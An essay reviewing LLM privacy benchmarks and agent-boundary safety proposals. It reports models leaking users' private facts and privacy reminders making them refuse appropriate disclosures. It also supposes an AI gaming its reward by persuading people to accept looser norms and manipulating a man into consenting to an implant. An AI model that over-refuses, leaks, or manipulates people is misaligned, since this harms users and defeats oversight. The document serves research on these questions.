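*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) introduced an early test, ConfAIde, with four tiers of increasing difficulty. In 39 percent of cases, GPT-4 revealed private information where people would not have, and ChatGPT did so in 57 percent. PrivacyLens, which Yijia Shao and colleagues published in 2024, tests models' actions as well as their answers to questions. It expands each set of parameters into a short story and then into a record of an assistant's steps, so researchers can ask a model whether a disclosure is acceptable and also see whether the model makes it. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) note in *PrivacyAlign* that PrivacyLens exposed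 a gap between the norms that models could state and what they did when a user gave them a task.

### What nine studies left out

In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models, including ConfAIde and PrivacyLens. They checked each against four requirements of the theory.

| Requirement | Works that met it |
|---|---|
| Treat privacy as appropriate flow, not as secrecy | 1 of 9 |
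| Judge flows by the norms of a social context | 0 of 9 |
| Specify all five parameters | 7 of 9 |
| Assess whether the norms are legitimate | 0 of 9 |

The works mostly used the theory to describe information flows but not to judge them. Many used "context" for the setting of a single task, such as planning a trip. They used laws or the opinions of paid participants in place of norms. PrivacyLens, for example, took its senders, recipients and transmission principles from American laws on medical, educational and financial records, and its subjects and types of information from crowd workers.

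Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that neither the law nor participants' opinions can stand in for norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy, and participants may dislike a justified practice, such as doctors reporting infections. The legal approach is also of little help with the tenant's letter, because few laws govern what people may tell their own landlords about themselves.

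The missing evaluative step matters most when the norm is unjust. If designers based their labels on the furniture trade's custom of disclosing past pay, an assistant that disclosed it would get full marks, and every company that used the assistant would routinely pass on past pay.

A designer could reasonably answer that the model does not need to perform the evaluation because people can do it once, while writing the labels. Lawmakers could similarly evaluate a type of information flow once and give judges a rule. But none of the nine works did this, and some expressly left the legitimacy of norms outside their scope. *Position* does not dismiss their results, but it recommends that researchers who use only part of the theory say so instead of claiming to measure privacy as Nissenbaum defines it.

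The labels in a fixed dataset also reflect the norms of the year when they were written. This protects the test from norm drift, but the test then keeps penalizing models for disclosures that people have since come to accept for good reasons.

### Reminders that make models refuse

Another weakness of ConfAIde and PrivacyLens was that all their scenarios described inappropriate disclosures, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025) added an appropriate counterpart to each scenario, producing 986 examples based on PrivacyLens and 540 based on ConfAIde. They asked three leading models of early 2025 whether each disclosure was okay.

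Each model received three versions of the question. One was neutral, one added a reminder to consider privacy norms, and one encouraged the model to share as much as possible while respecting privacy. The table gives results on the PrivacyLens examples for the first two versions.

| Model | Approved disclosures that were appropriate (neutral → reminder) | Appropriate disclosures that the model approved (neutral → reminder) |
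|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% → 91.3% | 69.0% → 40.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.6% → 93.2% | 75.7% → 61.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.2% → 95.6% | 62.7% → 43.8% |

The reminder made the models' approvals somewhat more reliable, but also made the models refuse many appropriate disclosures. On the ConfAIde examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved 75.2 percent of the appropriate disclosures after the neutral question and only 33.0 percent after the reminder, though its approvals were already 99 percent correct. The version that encouraged sharing increased approval of appropriate disclosures in only two of six comparisons. Rephrasing a question without changing its meaning also changed F1, a score that combines the two measures in the table, by up to 9.8 percent.

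Shvartzshnaider and Duddu found a similar problem in their own experiments. Models' answers changed when the question was paraphrased or the options on the rating scale were reordered. None of the nine works they reviewed had controlled for either change. This sensitivity is a fault of the models, whether or not the theory is sound. The scenario is the same in each version, so a model that followed any norm, even an unpopular one, would give the same answer.

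### The insurance agent's message

Yi and colleagues think many of the remaining mistakes come from scenarios that leave out important details. In one of their examples, an insurance agent sends her clients' insurance information to a coworker in a direct message on Slack, a workplace chat program. This is labeled inappropriate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro approved it, reasoning that colleagues generally use such messages securely for internal business.

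It is hard to call this an error. The message is ordinary work if the coworker is taking over the clients' files, but a breach if he is merely curious. The scenario gives only the channel, Slack, as its transmission principle and no condition such as the clients' consent, so an analyst cannot tell from it whether the coworker may pass the information on. When Yi and colleagues had a model choose which part of a PrivacyLens scenario to clarify, it usually chose the transmission principle, perhaps because the dataset often gives a channel where the theory calls for a condition.

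The researchers listed nine kinds of missing fact, including consent, purpose and the recipient's authority to receive the information, and had a language model add such facts to the scenarios. This improved the models' precision (the first measure in the table) by up to 13.3 percent and their recall (the second) by up to 22.3 percent. Six of the researchers, in two groups of three, also labeled 180 scenarios in their original and clarified forms, with nobody seeing both versions of the same one. The added facts reduced disagreement about inappropriate disclosures for all nine kinds of fact, and about appropriate ones for seven. In some cases disagreement disappeared, such as when the scenario said that the subject had consented.

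This is good evidence that missing facts cause some of the disagreement, but it probably overstates how much. The language model was given each scenario's label and told to add facts that supported it. It could add facts that made the insurance agent's message look worse, for instance, but not that the coworker was taking over the files. The added facts also helped about as much when they did not address what the model's explanation had assumed. The researchers suggest that models' explanations do not reflect how they reach their answers. It is also possible that any fact pointing toward the label would have helped.

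### Assistants with memory and tools

Newer tests give the assistant a store of personal information and check what it uses. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses ten fictional people with an average of 147 personal facts each, such as an income or a medical condition. Models write messages on a person's behalf to recipients such as a loan officer or a doctor. A fact that is necessary in one message can be inappropriate in another.

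The researchers had GPT-5 label the facts for each task in three roles taken from older privacy surveys: a person who guards privacy strictly, one who is pragmatic and one who is unconcerned. GPT-5 labeled each fact ten times in each role and could abstain. The test scores only the facts on which all three roles agree and treats the rest as ambiguous.

The models made many mistakes even on these cases. The researchers ran each task five times and counted a fact as a violation if it appeared even once in a message where it did not belong. GPT-5 revealed 25.1 percent of the facts it should sometimes have withheld, and the open model Qwen-3 32B revealed 69.1 percent. GPT-4o revealed 14.8 percent but included only 44 percent of the facts the messages needed.

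These figures describe a worst case over many messages. If an assistant has a 5 percent chance of wrongly mentioning an operation in any one letter, the chance of at least one such mention in five letters is about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵). GPT-5's rate was 0.1 percent after one task and 9.6 percent after forty. It reached 25.1 percent only with repeated runs, in which the model revealed different facts in response to identical instructions. The cumulative figure matters to a tenant who uses her assistant for years, but it does not mean that a quarter of the letters contained a violation.

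Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents that work across a person's messages, calendar, shopping list and other applications. Each of their 117 scenarios has a list of facts that the agent must share and another of facts that it must not. Twelve agents disclosed something forbidden in more than half of the scenarios. Their results separate carefulness from mere refusal:

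- Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 96.6 percent of the tasks and leaked in 98.3 percent of them.
- Claude Opus 4.7 completed 81.2 percent and leaked in 13.7 percent.
- Another agent leaked in only 18.8 percent of the scenarios, but it refused 41.9 percent of them. Among the tasks that it attempted, it leaked in 32.4 percent.

The researchers selected scenarios in which other models had leaked, so the leak rates can be used to compare agents but not to estimate how often they leak in daily use. Three simple safeguards cut the leak rate among attempted tasks by 33 to 36 percentage points and also improved task completion. This suggests that much of the leaking came from carelessness, since a real conflict between usefulness and privacy would have made it hard to improve both.

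The researchers also report that two people, working separately, agreed closely with the automatic scorer. This shows that the scorer can tell whether a forbidden fact appears in a message, but not that people would have forbidden the same facts. A language model developed the scenarios from 28 handwritten starting points, and the researchers checked a sample for plausibility.

*AgentCIScope* (October 2026) tests for leaks that arise over several steps with different tools, which earlier tests rarely captured. In its opening example, a personnel officer asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a job candidate using Gmail and Google Docs, and the agent violates contextual norms. The example shows that the problem persists in the newest models, but not how common it is. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (October 2026) tests for privacy risks that arise across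 separate sessions.

The same approach works for norms that have little to do with secrets. *BenchPreS* examines whether assistants apply a user's remembered preferences where they do not belong, as would happen if an assistant put jokes in a tenant's letter about the rent because she likes them. The models that followed preferences most closely also misapplied them more often.

### When annotators disagree

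Tamber and colleagues recruited 599 people online to compare pairs of messages written by assistants. These annotators marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed. Pairs of annotators agreed about leaks 78.4 percent of the time.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement and dividing the result by its maximum possible value. Annotators flagged more than half of the messages, so two people who marked at random at that rate would agree about 51 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.784 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.56, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators agreed on omissions almost as often, 75.8 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.12. They marked omissions in only 16.5 percent of messages, so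 chance alone would have produced agreement about 72 percent of the time.

These annotators had relatively clear cases to judge. They saw a pair of messages only if three language models had all found a leak in at least one of the two. The researchers also dropped annotations marked "unsure" and recruited more annotators when there was no clear majority. But annotators saw only the messages, without the emails and files behind them, so some of the disagreement about omissions may have arisen because they didn't know the facts.

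The recent tests therefore draw their labels from quite different people, and sometimes from no people at all.

| Test | Who decides what is appropriate | What happens to disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Earlier datasets, with appropriate examples added | Each keeps one label, and the researchers add facts |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | GPT-5 in three roles | They do not count |
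| Goel and Gurevych | A language model, from handwritten starting points | Facts on neither list do not count |
| Tamber and colleagues | At least two paid annotators for each pair of messages | More annotators join |

The choice affects what a low score means. If the tenant's assistant mentions her therapist, nearly everyone who knows the facts will object, so the model has made an error. If it mentions her operation and half of them approve, the score mostly reflects whose opinion the label recorded. This is the indeterminacy that Rule and Birnhack criticized, and here researchers can measure it.

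Suppose a test contains 100 disclosures, of which 80 are clear and 20 divide informed people 60 to 40. Each label is the majority's judgment. Two models judge all the clear cases correctly. On the other 20, one matches the majority every time and scores 100 overall, while the other matches the minority and scores 80. The second model looks much worse, although 40% of informed people agree with it on each case it was marked wrong.

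As with analysts, though, when two annotators disagree, one may have made a mistake. Researchers could find out by giving annotators the full facts and one another's reasons, then asking again. Any remaining disagreement would be a better estimate of indeterminacy than the disagreement in the first round. Tamber and colleagues suspect that some would remain, since they write that privacy norms "may be pluralistic, not just noisy".

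Language models cannot settle the matter by acting as judges either. In the same study, four models agreed with one another about leaks with an average kappa of 0.47, which rose to 0.71 when the researchers showed them the human annotations. But in the condition closest to normal use, the models' agreement with 60 labels that the researchers had written by hand and considered correct rose only from 0.45 to 0.54.

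### Training on contextual norms

Developers can also use labels to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for better answers so that it gives them more often. Lan et al. (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on only about 700 artificial examples, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens. According to Tamber and colleagues, the reward depended on whether particular words appeared in the answer. Such a rule would catch "knee operation" in the tenant's letter but could miss "my surgeon told me to stay at home".

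Tamber and colleagues instead based the reward on a language model that read the human annotations before comparing answers. This reward raised the share of messages from a small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, that neither leaked nor omitted anything important from 19.1 to 32.6 percent. The word-matching reward raised it to 21.9 percent. A third reward, from a model trained on the annotators' votes, cut leaks from 56.1 to 27.8 percent but raised omissions from 53.4 to 62.4 percent, so Nemotron became more private partly by writing less useful messages.

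For the third reward, the researchers averaged the votes on each pair of messages, which hides disagreement, as it did in the survey about sleep monitors. If strong votes for and against mentioning the operation cancel out, the model learns nothing from a case that people feel strongly about.

Training can work well on clear cases. In *It Takes Two* (2026), which uses the memory test by Mireshghallah and colleagues, an untrained small model had wrongly revealed about 26 percent of the facts after 48 tasks. The same model revealed about 21 percent when trained by the method of Lan et al. and less than 5 percent when trained by the paper's own method. Training for other goals can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) finds that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may volunteer details in a visa application, such as an inheritance dispute.

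Some researchers would drop the common norm and learn each user's own limits. *CIDER* (2026) records what 169 real users were willing to disclose across 60 scenarios, and *PrivacyReasoner* (2026) argues for predicting an individual's concerns instead of enforcing general rules. This would settle whether to mention the tenant's operation, because the information is hers. But if her inbox also shows that her flatmate has lost his job, her limits do not settle what the landlord may learn about him. An assistant that followed only its user would treat privacy as personal control, a view Nissenbaum rejects.

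### Whether clear cases are enough

Designers can reply that a useful test need not resolve every dispute. A spelling test that avoids words with two accepted spellings still shows who can't spell. Mireshghallah and colleagues scored only unanimous cases, and models still made many mistakes on them.

Some failures in the other tests are just as clear. Tamber and colleagues describe a message in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to give only a general reason for someone's absence but disclosed details of a safehouse and police protection. In another, GPT-5.5 asked a foundation for $12,500 toward a community health fair and included the balance of the organization's checking account. Disagreement about the purposes of housing or medicine would not excuse either message. When the prompt stressed privacy, GPT-5.5 had the lowest leak rate of the models in that study, but it still leaked in 14.5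 percent of the scenarios.

The reply is convincing for comparing models and finding gross errors, but it is weaker as a way to avoid the question of whose norms count, because somebody still decides which cases are clear. GPT-5 labeling cases in three roles is not equivalent to three people labeling them, and GPT-5 was also among the models tested. Mireshghallah's group relies on earlier findings that language models agree with people about what is private or are more cautious. But a cautious labeler could mark a harmless disclosure as a violation in all three roles. Human annotators have blind spots too. The annotators in *PrivacyAlign* came from more than 20 countries, but all were fluent in English, and the researchers warn that a model trained on their judgments may neglect the expectations of groups they did not include.

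A high score on clear cases is also weak evidence of how a model would handle an unclear one like the tenant's operation. The most promising suggestion for such cases is from Yi and colleagues, who propose that an assistant could ask its user or look up the missing facts, but current tests leave little room for this. In their main experiment, the model could answer only yes or no. The memory test calls for a complete message, and Goel and Gurevych count an empty or evasive reply as a refusal. An assistant that asked the tenant whether she wanted to mention her operation might therefore lose marks, even though a careful secretary would ask the same question.

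## What the objections mean for agent boundaries as an AI safety target

The labels in these tests record what some group of people thought appropriate at the time. Researchers who worry about much more powerful AI systems have looked for a standard that depends less on opinion. They propose that an AI system is safe if it does not cross other agents' boundaries without permission. An agent here is anything that makes decisions, such as a person, and its boundary is whatever separates it from its surroundings, such as skin.

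The idea of agent boundaries came from game theory and biology, not from Nissenbaum's work on privacy, so comparing the two is an inference. But under both, interference with an existing arrangement is suspect until someone justifies it, and the main objections to contextual integrity have close counterparts for agent boundaries.

### From cell membranes to a safety specification

*«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a network's firewall, a lasting separation between social groups, and a national border. He says a boundary is more than a social norm, because it marks a division in the world that isn't entirely a matter of the system's judgment.

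Critch uses boundaries to address a problem in bargaining theory. Standard theories work out the deal between two negotiators partly from what each would get if the talks failed, which economists call the disagreement point. The theories treat that point as fixed, but the negotiators can change it. For example, a negotiator who receives a threat may have the other person arrested instead of going home. Critch argues that people need a safe place to walk away to, which for many is their home, and that boundaries and the customs that protect them keep the disagreement point stable.

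David Dalrymple, who writes online as "davidad", turned the idea into a proposed specification for AI. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he proposed that a computer check an AI system's plans against a mathematical model of the world before anyone acts on them. The check requires an exact statement of what to avoid, which Dalrymple sought to give without a full account of human values. His "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis" is that there is a set of features, simple enough for people to understand, that would very probably ensure humanity's survival if they all stayed near zero. His main candidates for these features were violations of boundaries.

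*Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) collects davidad's statements on the subject (MVP is the software term "minimum viable product"). In 2022 he imagined a powerful AI that would act as a night watchman, guaranteeing its citizens a baseline of security and nothing more. It would be scored on how the worst-off citizen fared, counting both violations of that person's boundaries and any shortfall in basic natural resources. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he says he wants to formalize rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He agrees that clean air and water would probably need separate rules.

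Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a program at the British government's research agency ARIA. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so the program would concentrate on tools for mathematical verification. His leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof of its correctness. Nora Ammann succeeded him and wrote the program's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), which starts with cybersecurity and does not include agent boundaries among its specifications. Neither document gives philosophical problems with boundaries as a reason for the change.

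### Four parts of a boundary-based target

Critch and Dalrymple do not divide the target this way, but any version of it needs four parts:

1. an account of what counts as an agent;
2. an account of what counts as crossing its boundary;
3. a default against crossing;
4. exceptions to the default, such as consent.

A firewall has all four parts. The network's owner decides which machines are inside, any traffic from outside counts as an attempt to cross, the default is to block it, and a written list names the exceptions. For people, each part is open to an objection that critics have made to contextual integrity. The individuation objection applies to the accounts of agents and crossings, the conservatism objection to the default, and the indeterminacy objection to the exceptions.

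### Measuring a boundary in bits

Critch hoped to define boundaries in terms that different observers could verify. He used a concept from statistics, the Markov blanket, which is a set of variables that separates two parts of a system. Someone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. If you knew a woman's internal state and exactly what her skin, eyes and ears were registering, a wall thermometer would not help you predict whether she was about to shiver.

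In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch divides the world at each moment into an agent's interior (V, for "viscera"), its perceptions (P), its actions (A) and its environment (E). Perceptions and actions together form the boundary. Influence should enter only through perceptions and leave only through actions. Two quantities measure how far a real system falls short of this:

- infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)
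- exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

The prime marks the next moment, and I(X ; Y | Z) is the number of bits that X and Y reveal about each other to someone who already knows Z. The boundary is perfect if both quantities are zero.

Suppose an AI system flips a fair coin, and a woman raises her left hand for heads and her right for tails. If she looks at the coin and decides to follow it, the result reaches her through her eyes, so infiltration is zero. If she can't see the coin and an implant in her arm moves her hand, infiltration is 1 bit. The formula therefore gives different values for informing someone and controlling her body, which is what a safety engineer would want.

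Critch's infiltration measure does not distinguish between informing a person and deceiving her. If an AI shows her a forged letter, the forgery enters through her eyes, so infiltration is zero. Similarly, exfiltration would count a scanner that read her thoughts, but not a doctor who told her neighbor about her drinking, because the secret left her mind through her own speech. Critch does not give these examples, but they follow from his formulas. An AI could therefore respect everyone's boundaries in this sense while repeating everything it was told in confidence.

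Critch does recognize such confidences elsewhere. In his first post, a woman called Betty keeps her romantic life private from her colleagues, in a culture with a norm against discussing relationships at work. Nissenbaum would call this an informational norm. A boundary-based target would need that norm as well as the formula to protect Betty from a friend who tells her colleagues.

### Persons, households and states

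The formula also gives many boundaries but no way to tell which ones matter. Andy Clark argues in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the boundary the Markov property picks out in a living thing is neither unique nor fixed. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to locate the mind's boundaries, and concludes that they are nested and sometimes include things in the environment. For example, if a man with a poor memory writes everything down, the boundary of his mind might include his notebook.

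According to *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, people are also parts of larger agents such as families, companies and countries. The post also notes that a rock has a fairly clear boundary that outlasts a living thing's, though nobody would call a rock an agent.

Researchers can exclude the rock with either of two tests. Critch requires a living system to make decisions that keep it in existence. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2023) define agents roughly as systems that would change their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. But a company passes both tests, since it works to stay in business and would stop advertising if advertisements stopped bringing in customers. Neither test determines whether an AI should protect the company or the workers inside it. Kenton and colleagues warn that mistakes in modeling agents can lead to mistakes in a safety analysis.

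Suppose a man has told the AI assistant that runs his house to block all outgoing messages, and his wife asks it to contact a women's shelter. Critch's list of boundaries includes both the fence around a family's yard and a person's skin, so either the household or the wife could count as the agent. If the household is the agent and the husband speaks for it, the message crosses its boundary without permission. If the wife is the agent, blocking the message stops her actions from reaching the outside world. An engineer has to decide which agent takes priority, because measuring how much information crosses each boundary does not determine the answer.

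The obvious solution is to prioritize the boundaries around individual people. Dalrymple agreed that "to first order" he meant the boundaries around moral patients (beings whose interests matter morally), namely humans. People are much easier to tell apart than the contexts that contextual integrity relies on. Two analysts may disagree over whether a factory clinic belongs to health care or to employment, but they will still agree on how many people are in it.

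The solution has two drawbacks. First, it does not settle when a person's boundary begins or ends. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks when a fetus gets its own boundary, and whether euthanasia always violates one. Second, it leaves institutions unprotected. An AI could empty a trade union's bank account and delete its membership list without touching anyone's body. Dalrymple accepted that boundaries might also protect nations and institutions to some degree, but that raises the question of priority again.

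Engineers also have to find the agents in data. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) points out that agents move. If a model's variables describe fixed places, such as the contents of each cubic centimeter of a house, no fixed set of them surrounds a woman who may walk into the kitchen or the garden. A commenter replied that variables need not describe places, and the post's title now includes a qualification. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) also treats such problems as solvable, but notes that all real boundaries leak information, so engineers have to decide how much leakage to tolerate.

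### How much counts as a crossing

People often affect each other's bodies in small ways. The comment about euthanasia also raises the question of how much of a toxin someone may give another person before it becomes a violation, with the examples of exhaled carbon dioxide, a little alcohol and a lot of alcohol. A specification with no threshold would forbid breathing near other people, so it has to set one, but people set such limits differently for a factory, a bar and a nursery.

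Small crossings can also add up, as small changes in norms do. Critch leaves open how to combine infiltration over time, and suggests an average or the maximum, among other options. Suppose a system influences a man by 0.01 bits a day for a year without his senses registering it, and each day's influence is new. The daily average and maximum are both 0.01 bits, but the total is 3.65 bits. If a specification used the average or the maximum, the year would count as no worse than a single day.

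An AI can also do great harm without crossing a boundary. A participant in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* imagines an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines, so that everyone dies without the AI ever touching them. A defender of boundaries replies that if the AI had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, and so a boundary violation.

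This reply works only if someone made a promise. Dalrymple's baseline of natural resources covers more cases, because people who starve fall short of it whether or not anyone promised to feed them. But a guarantee of resources goes beyond a rule against crossing boundaries, and somebody has to decide how much it includes.

### What the default protects

A default against crossing protects what people already have. To decide which fallback a negotiator can rely on, Critch first looks for a physical barrier, then for a social convention that protects one. If neither exists, he asks what the parties would have agreed to behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of them they would be. That question could show that a fence is unjust, but in this order nobody asks it when a fence already exists.

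A bargaining example shows what this costs the weaker party. Suppose a landowner and a laborer can together grow a harvest worth $100. The Nash bargaining solution, one of the theories Critch discusses, chooses the split that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would earn without a deal. If the landowner could earn $40 from the land without the laborer, and the laborer would earn nothing alone, the landowner gets $70 and the laborer $30. If neither could earn anything alone, each would get $50. The landowner gets the extra $20 because the theory takes the landowner's boundary around the land as given.

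This resembles the objection to Nissenbaum's presumption in favor of entrenched norms, but it concerns property rather than custom. In 2022 Dalrymple suggested that an AI should guarantee everyone enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living, which promises more to the rich than to the poor. His proposed night watchman would instead guarantee everyone the same baseline, which favors people who have little.

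Power raises the same problem. In a 2023 statement about conflicts that involve powerful AIs with alien minds, Dalrymple said a night watchman should perhaps only defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors". For individual people this is humane, since even an attacker has a right not to be injured needlessly. But if states have boundaries too, a watchman that defended every boundary would protect a government that was imprisoning its critics. This is an inference, and Dalrymple could avoid the problem by putting individuals first, but the watchman would then have to interfere with the government instead of leaving everyone alone.

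A safety specification can still treat the status quo as the default even if it no longer mentions boundaries. One example in Ammann's plan limits the probability of harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", meaning what would happen if the system did not act. Suppose an electricity company cuts off a poor district first whenever power runs short. An AI that took over the job and kept the same order would cause no additional harm by that measure. An engineer could add a fairness specification, but the comparison with doing nothing would not reveal the problem by itself.

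Conservatism is a weaker objection when the boundary is a person's skin. Everyone has a body, so a rule against cutting people protects the laborer as much as the landowner. The rule still has a drawback, because some of the worst things that happen to people happen inside their bodies.

### The surgeon and the unconscious patient

Dalrymple's example of a justified boundary crossing is a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut her open to remove a tumor. Without some provision for consent, an overzealous protector would prevent the surgery. Dalrymple hoped that Critch's "boundary protocols", procedures for opening a boundary safely, would cover such cases, but in 2024 he did not yet see how to work out the mathematics.

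Suppose a cyclist slips on ice and arrives at the hospital unconscious, with a ruptured spleen. She will die within the hour unless a surgeon operates. The proposal's default forbids the operation because she has not given permission. This is an inference, since the patient in Dalrymple's example can agree.

Telling the AI to minimize boundary violations does not help either. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes an account of Dalrymple's plan in which the system could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, which come from outside the boundary, but probably not deaths from cancer, because a tumor grows inside it. The cyclist's bleeding is also internal and no other agent caused it, so by that reasoning the surgeon's knife would be the only violation in the case.

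Critch's account of a peaceful crossing can support either answer about whether the surgeon violates the cyclist's boundary. He describes two single-celled organisms, paramecia, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Neither violates the other's boundary if each one's decision rule keeps operating and leads it to open up. The cyclist can't decide anything, so by that test the surgeon violates her boundary. But Critch also cares about whether a living system continues to exist as a decision-maker, and only the operation can ensure that she does.

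In an emergency, doctors generally treat an unconscious patient as if she had agreed to treatment, unless they have reason to believe she would refuse. This health care norm covers a surgeon because of her role and the purpose of her work, and it would not excuse a passer-by who tried to operate. To apply it, an AI has to know that the building is a hospital and the person with the knife is a surgeon. Making this exception to a physical boundary therefore depends on the social contexts that the boundary was supposed to make unnecessary.

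It also brings back indeterminacy. Suppose the cyclist carries a card, signed six years ago, refusing blood transfusions on religious grounds, but her sister says she has since left the church. Careful doctors might disagree about whether to follow the card or the sister, and the formula for infiltration gives no weight to either. Most emergency patients carry no such card, so the usual rule settles most cases, but an AI advising thousands of hospitals would regularly encounter the hard ones.

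Caring for children requires exceptions to boundaries every day. A father who holds his screaming three-year-old still for a vaccination overrides her decision, and few people would blame him. By fifteen, her refusal counts for a good deal, though nobody can say exactly when it began to. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* similarly observes that babies acquire boundaries gradually and dying people gradually lose them. The commenter would ask which boundaries suit people's situation and goals, instead of starting from fixed ones. That is a reasonable way to treat children, but it gives up much of the objectivity that made boundaries attractive.

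Respecting one person's boundary sometimes exposes others to violation. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* discusses the example of killing Hitler in 1940. The participant defending boundaries considers a rule that minimizes net violations, but dislikes how close it comes to utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences. This participant also grants that consent does not always cancel a violation.

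Dalrymple's score for the night watchman gives a definite answer because only the worst-off citizen counts. Suppose one plan would harm one person, with a score of −5, and another would harm a million people, with a score of −4 each. The watchman would choose to harm the million. Many people would reject that answer, which suggests that a precise rule can remove indeterminacy and still give the wrong verdict.

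### Which objections a fixed boundary avoids

Some boundaries depend on current social norms, such as property lines or the distance at which a stranger stands too close. Designers can fix others in advance, such as the skin or a written list of forbidden acts. A comment on Dalrymple's 2024 dialogue favors using culture and local law to choose among several possible boundaries, partly because this would fit existing policies. The table compares how the objections apply to the two kinds of boundary.

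| Objection | Boundaries set by current norms | Boundaries that designers fix |
|---|---|---|
| Individuation | Households, property and communities differ from place to place | Designers still have to choose between persons, firms and states |
| Conservatism | Protects customary holdings and authority | Protects the designers' judgment and whatever lies inside the line |
| Indeterminacy | Exceptions need weighing | Exceptions need weighing |
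| No norm for a new practice | Applies in full | Mostly avoided |
| Norm drift | Applies in full | Avoided for the line itself, but not for consent |

A fixed boundary has its clearest advantage with new technology. Prégent objected that contextual integrity has no benchmark for a disruptive technology until new norms have settled. But a rule against putting devices under people's skin without their agreement applies even to an implant invented yesterday. The rule is less useful for practices that never touch the body, which include most of those in the privacy debate.

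A fixed boundary, such as a person's skin, is also better protected against norm drift, because it does not move when people get used to something. If the target allows crossings with consent, however, drift can return as people change what they agree to.

### When the system changes the norms that judge it

Diamantis imagined a company that slowly accustomed its customers to looser practices. A capable AI system could do this more effectively, because it would take part in the daily conversations that form people's expectations. Critch lists a related problem in AI alignment, which he calls preference plasticity. If people's preferences change over time, it is hard to say what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with them. Apart from the points attributed to Diamantis and Critch, this argument is an inference from the objections to contextual integrity.

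Norms can loosen without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer surveys users every year about what an assistant may disclose, then trains the assistant on their answers. Because of some flaw in the training, the assistant discloses slightly more than they approved. Over the year, users get used to some of the extra disclosure, so the next survey records a looser norm, and the developer trains the assistant on that.

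If the assistant exceeds the accepted level by *d* points on average, and people get used to a fraction *a* of the excess each year, the norm rises by *a* × *d* points a year. With invented values of *d* = 2 and *a* = 0.5, it rises 10 points in a decade, though the real value of *a* may be small. If the assistant's errors in each direction balanced out, *d* would be zero and the norm would stay where it was. Many of the mistakes made by a thousand human secretaries cancel out because they differ, but a single model that serves millions of people repeats the same bias everywhere.

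If developers reward a system for acting within people's norms, it can earn the reward by behaving well or by persuading people to accept more. A more capable system might discover the second method on its own. Its score would look the same either way unless someone kept a record of the earlier norms.

Fixed boundaries don't remove this risk, because a persuasive system can get people to consent. Suppose an AI is trying to get a man to accept an implant that monitors his heart, and it can predict his reactions well enough to choose an argument that will work. He hears the argument, thinks about it and signs the form, giving permission with zero infiltration.

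The questioner in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* raises a similar worry, that someone who could scan and simulate another person's brain would no longer need to treat that person as sovereign. Dalrymple suggests that an AI could model humans as players in a cooperative game even if it understood them well enough to see them as "NPCs", the computer-controlled characters in a video game. He adds that he hasn't thought much about it. This would give people a formal place in the AI's calculations but leave open which ways of influencing them are fair.

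### What each response gives up

Designers could respond to these problems in at least four ways, each with a drawback. The table applies each response to the case of the unconscious cyclist.

| Response | What it gives up | The cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prohibitions beneath contextual norms | Good exceptions that nobody foresaw | Dies, unless the list allows for emergencies |
| Norms frozen at a date | Later moral progress | The surgeon follows the emergency rule of that date |
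| Norms that a public procedure updates | Speed, and some protection for minorities | The surgeon follows the rule the public last approved |
| Disputed cases referred to people | Speed and scale | The doctor on duty decides, if there is time |

Fixed prohibitions resemble Diamantis's proposal to ban some practices everywhere. An AI would first check a short list of prohibited actions, such as killing a person or disabling the means of shutting it down, and would follow contextual norms for everything else. Dalrymple defends such prohibitions by pointing to laws, which he thinks have greatly reduced the bad things people do by becoming more precise.

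Even a precise prohibition can forbid too much. Under the rule "Never cut a person who has not agreed", the cyclist would die. An exception for surgeons in emergencies would save her, but the designers would then have to define "surgeon" and "emergency". Prohibitions therefore suit acts that almost no context would justify. They do little about ordinary injustice, since an employer can underpay women for decades without committing any of the prohibited acts.

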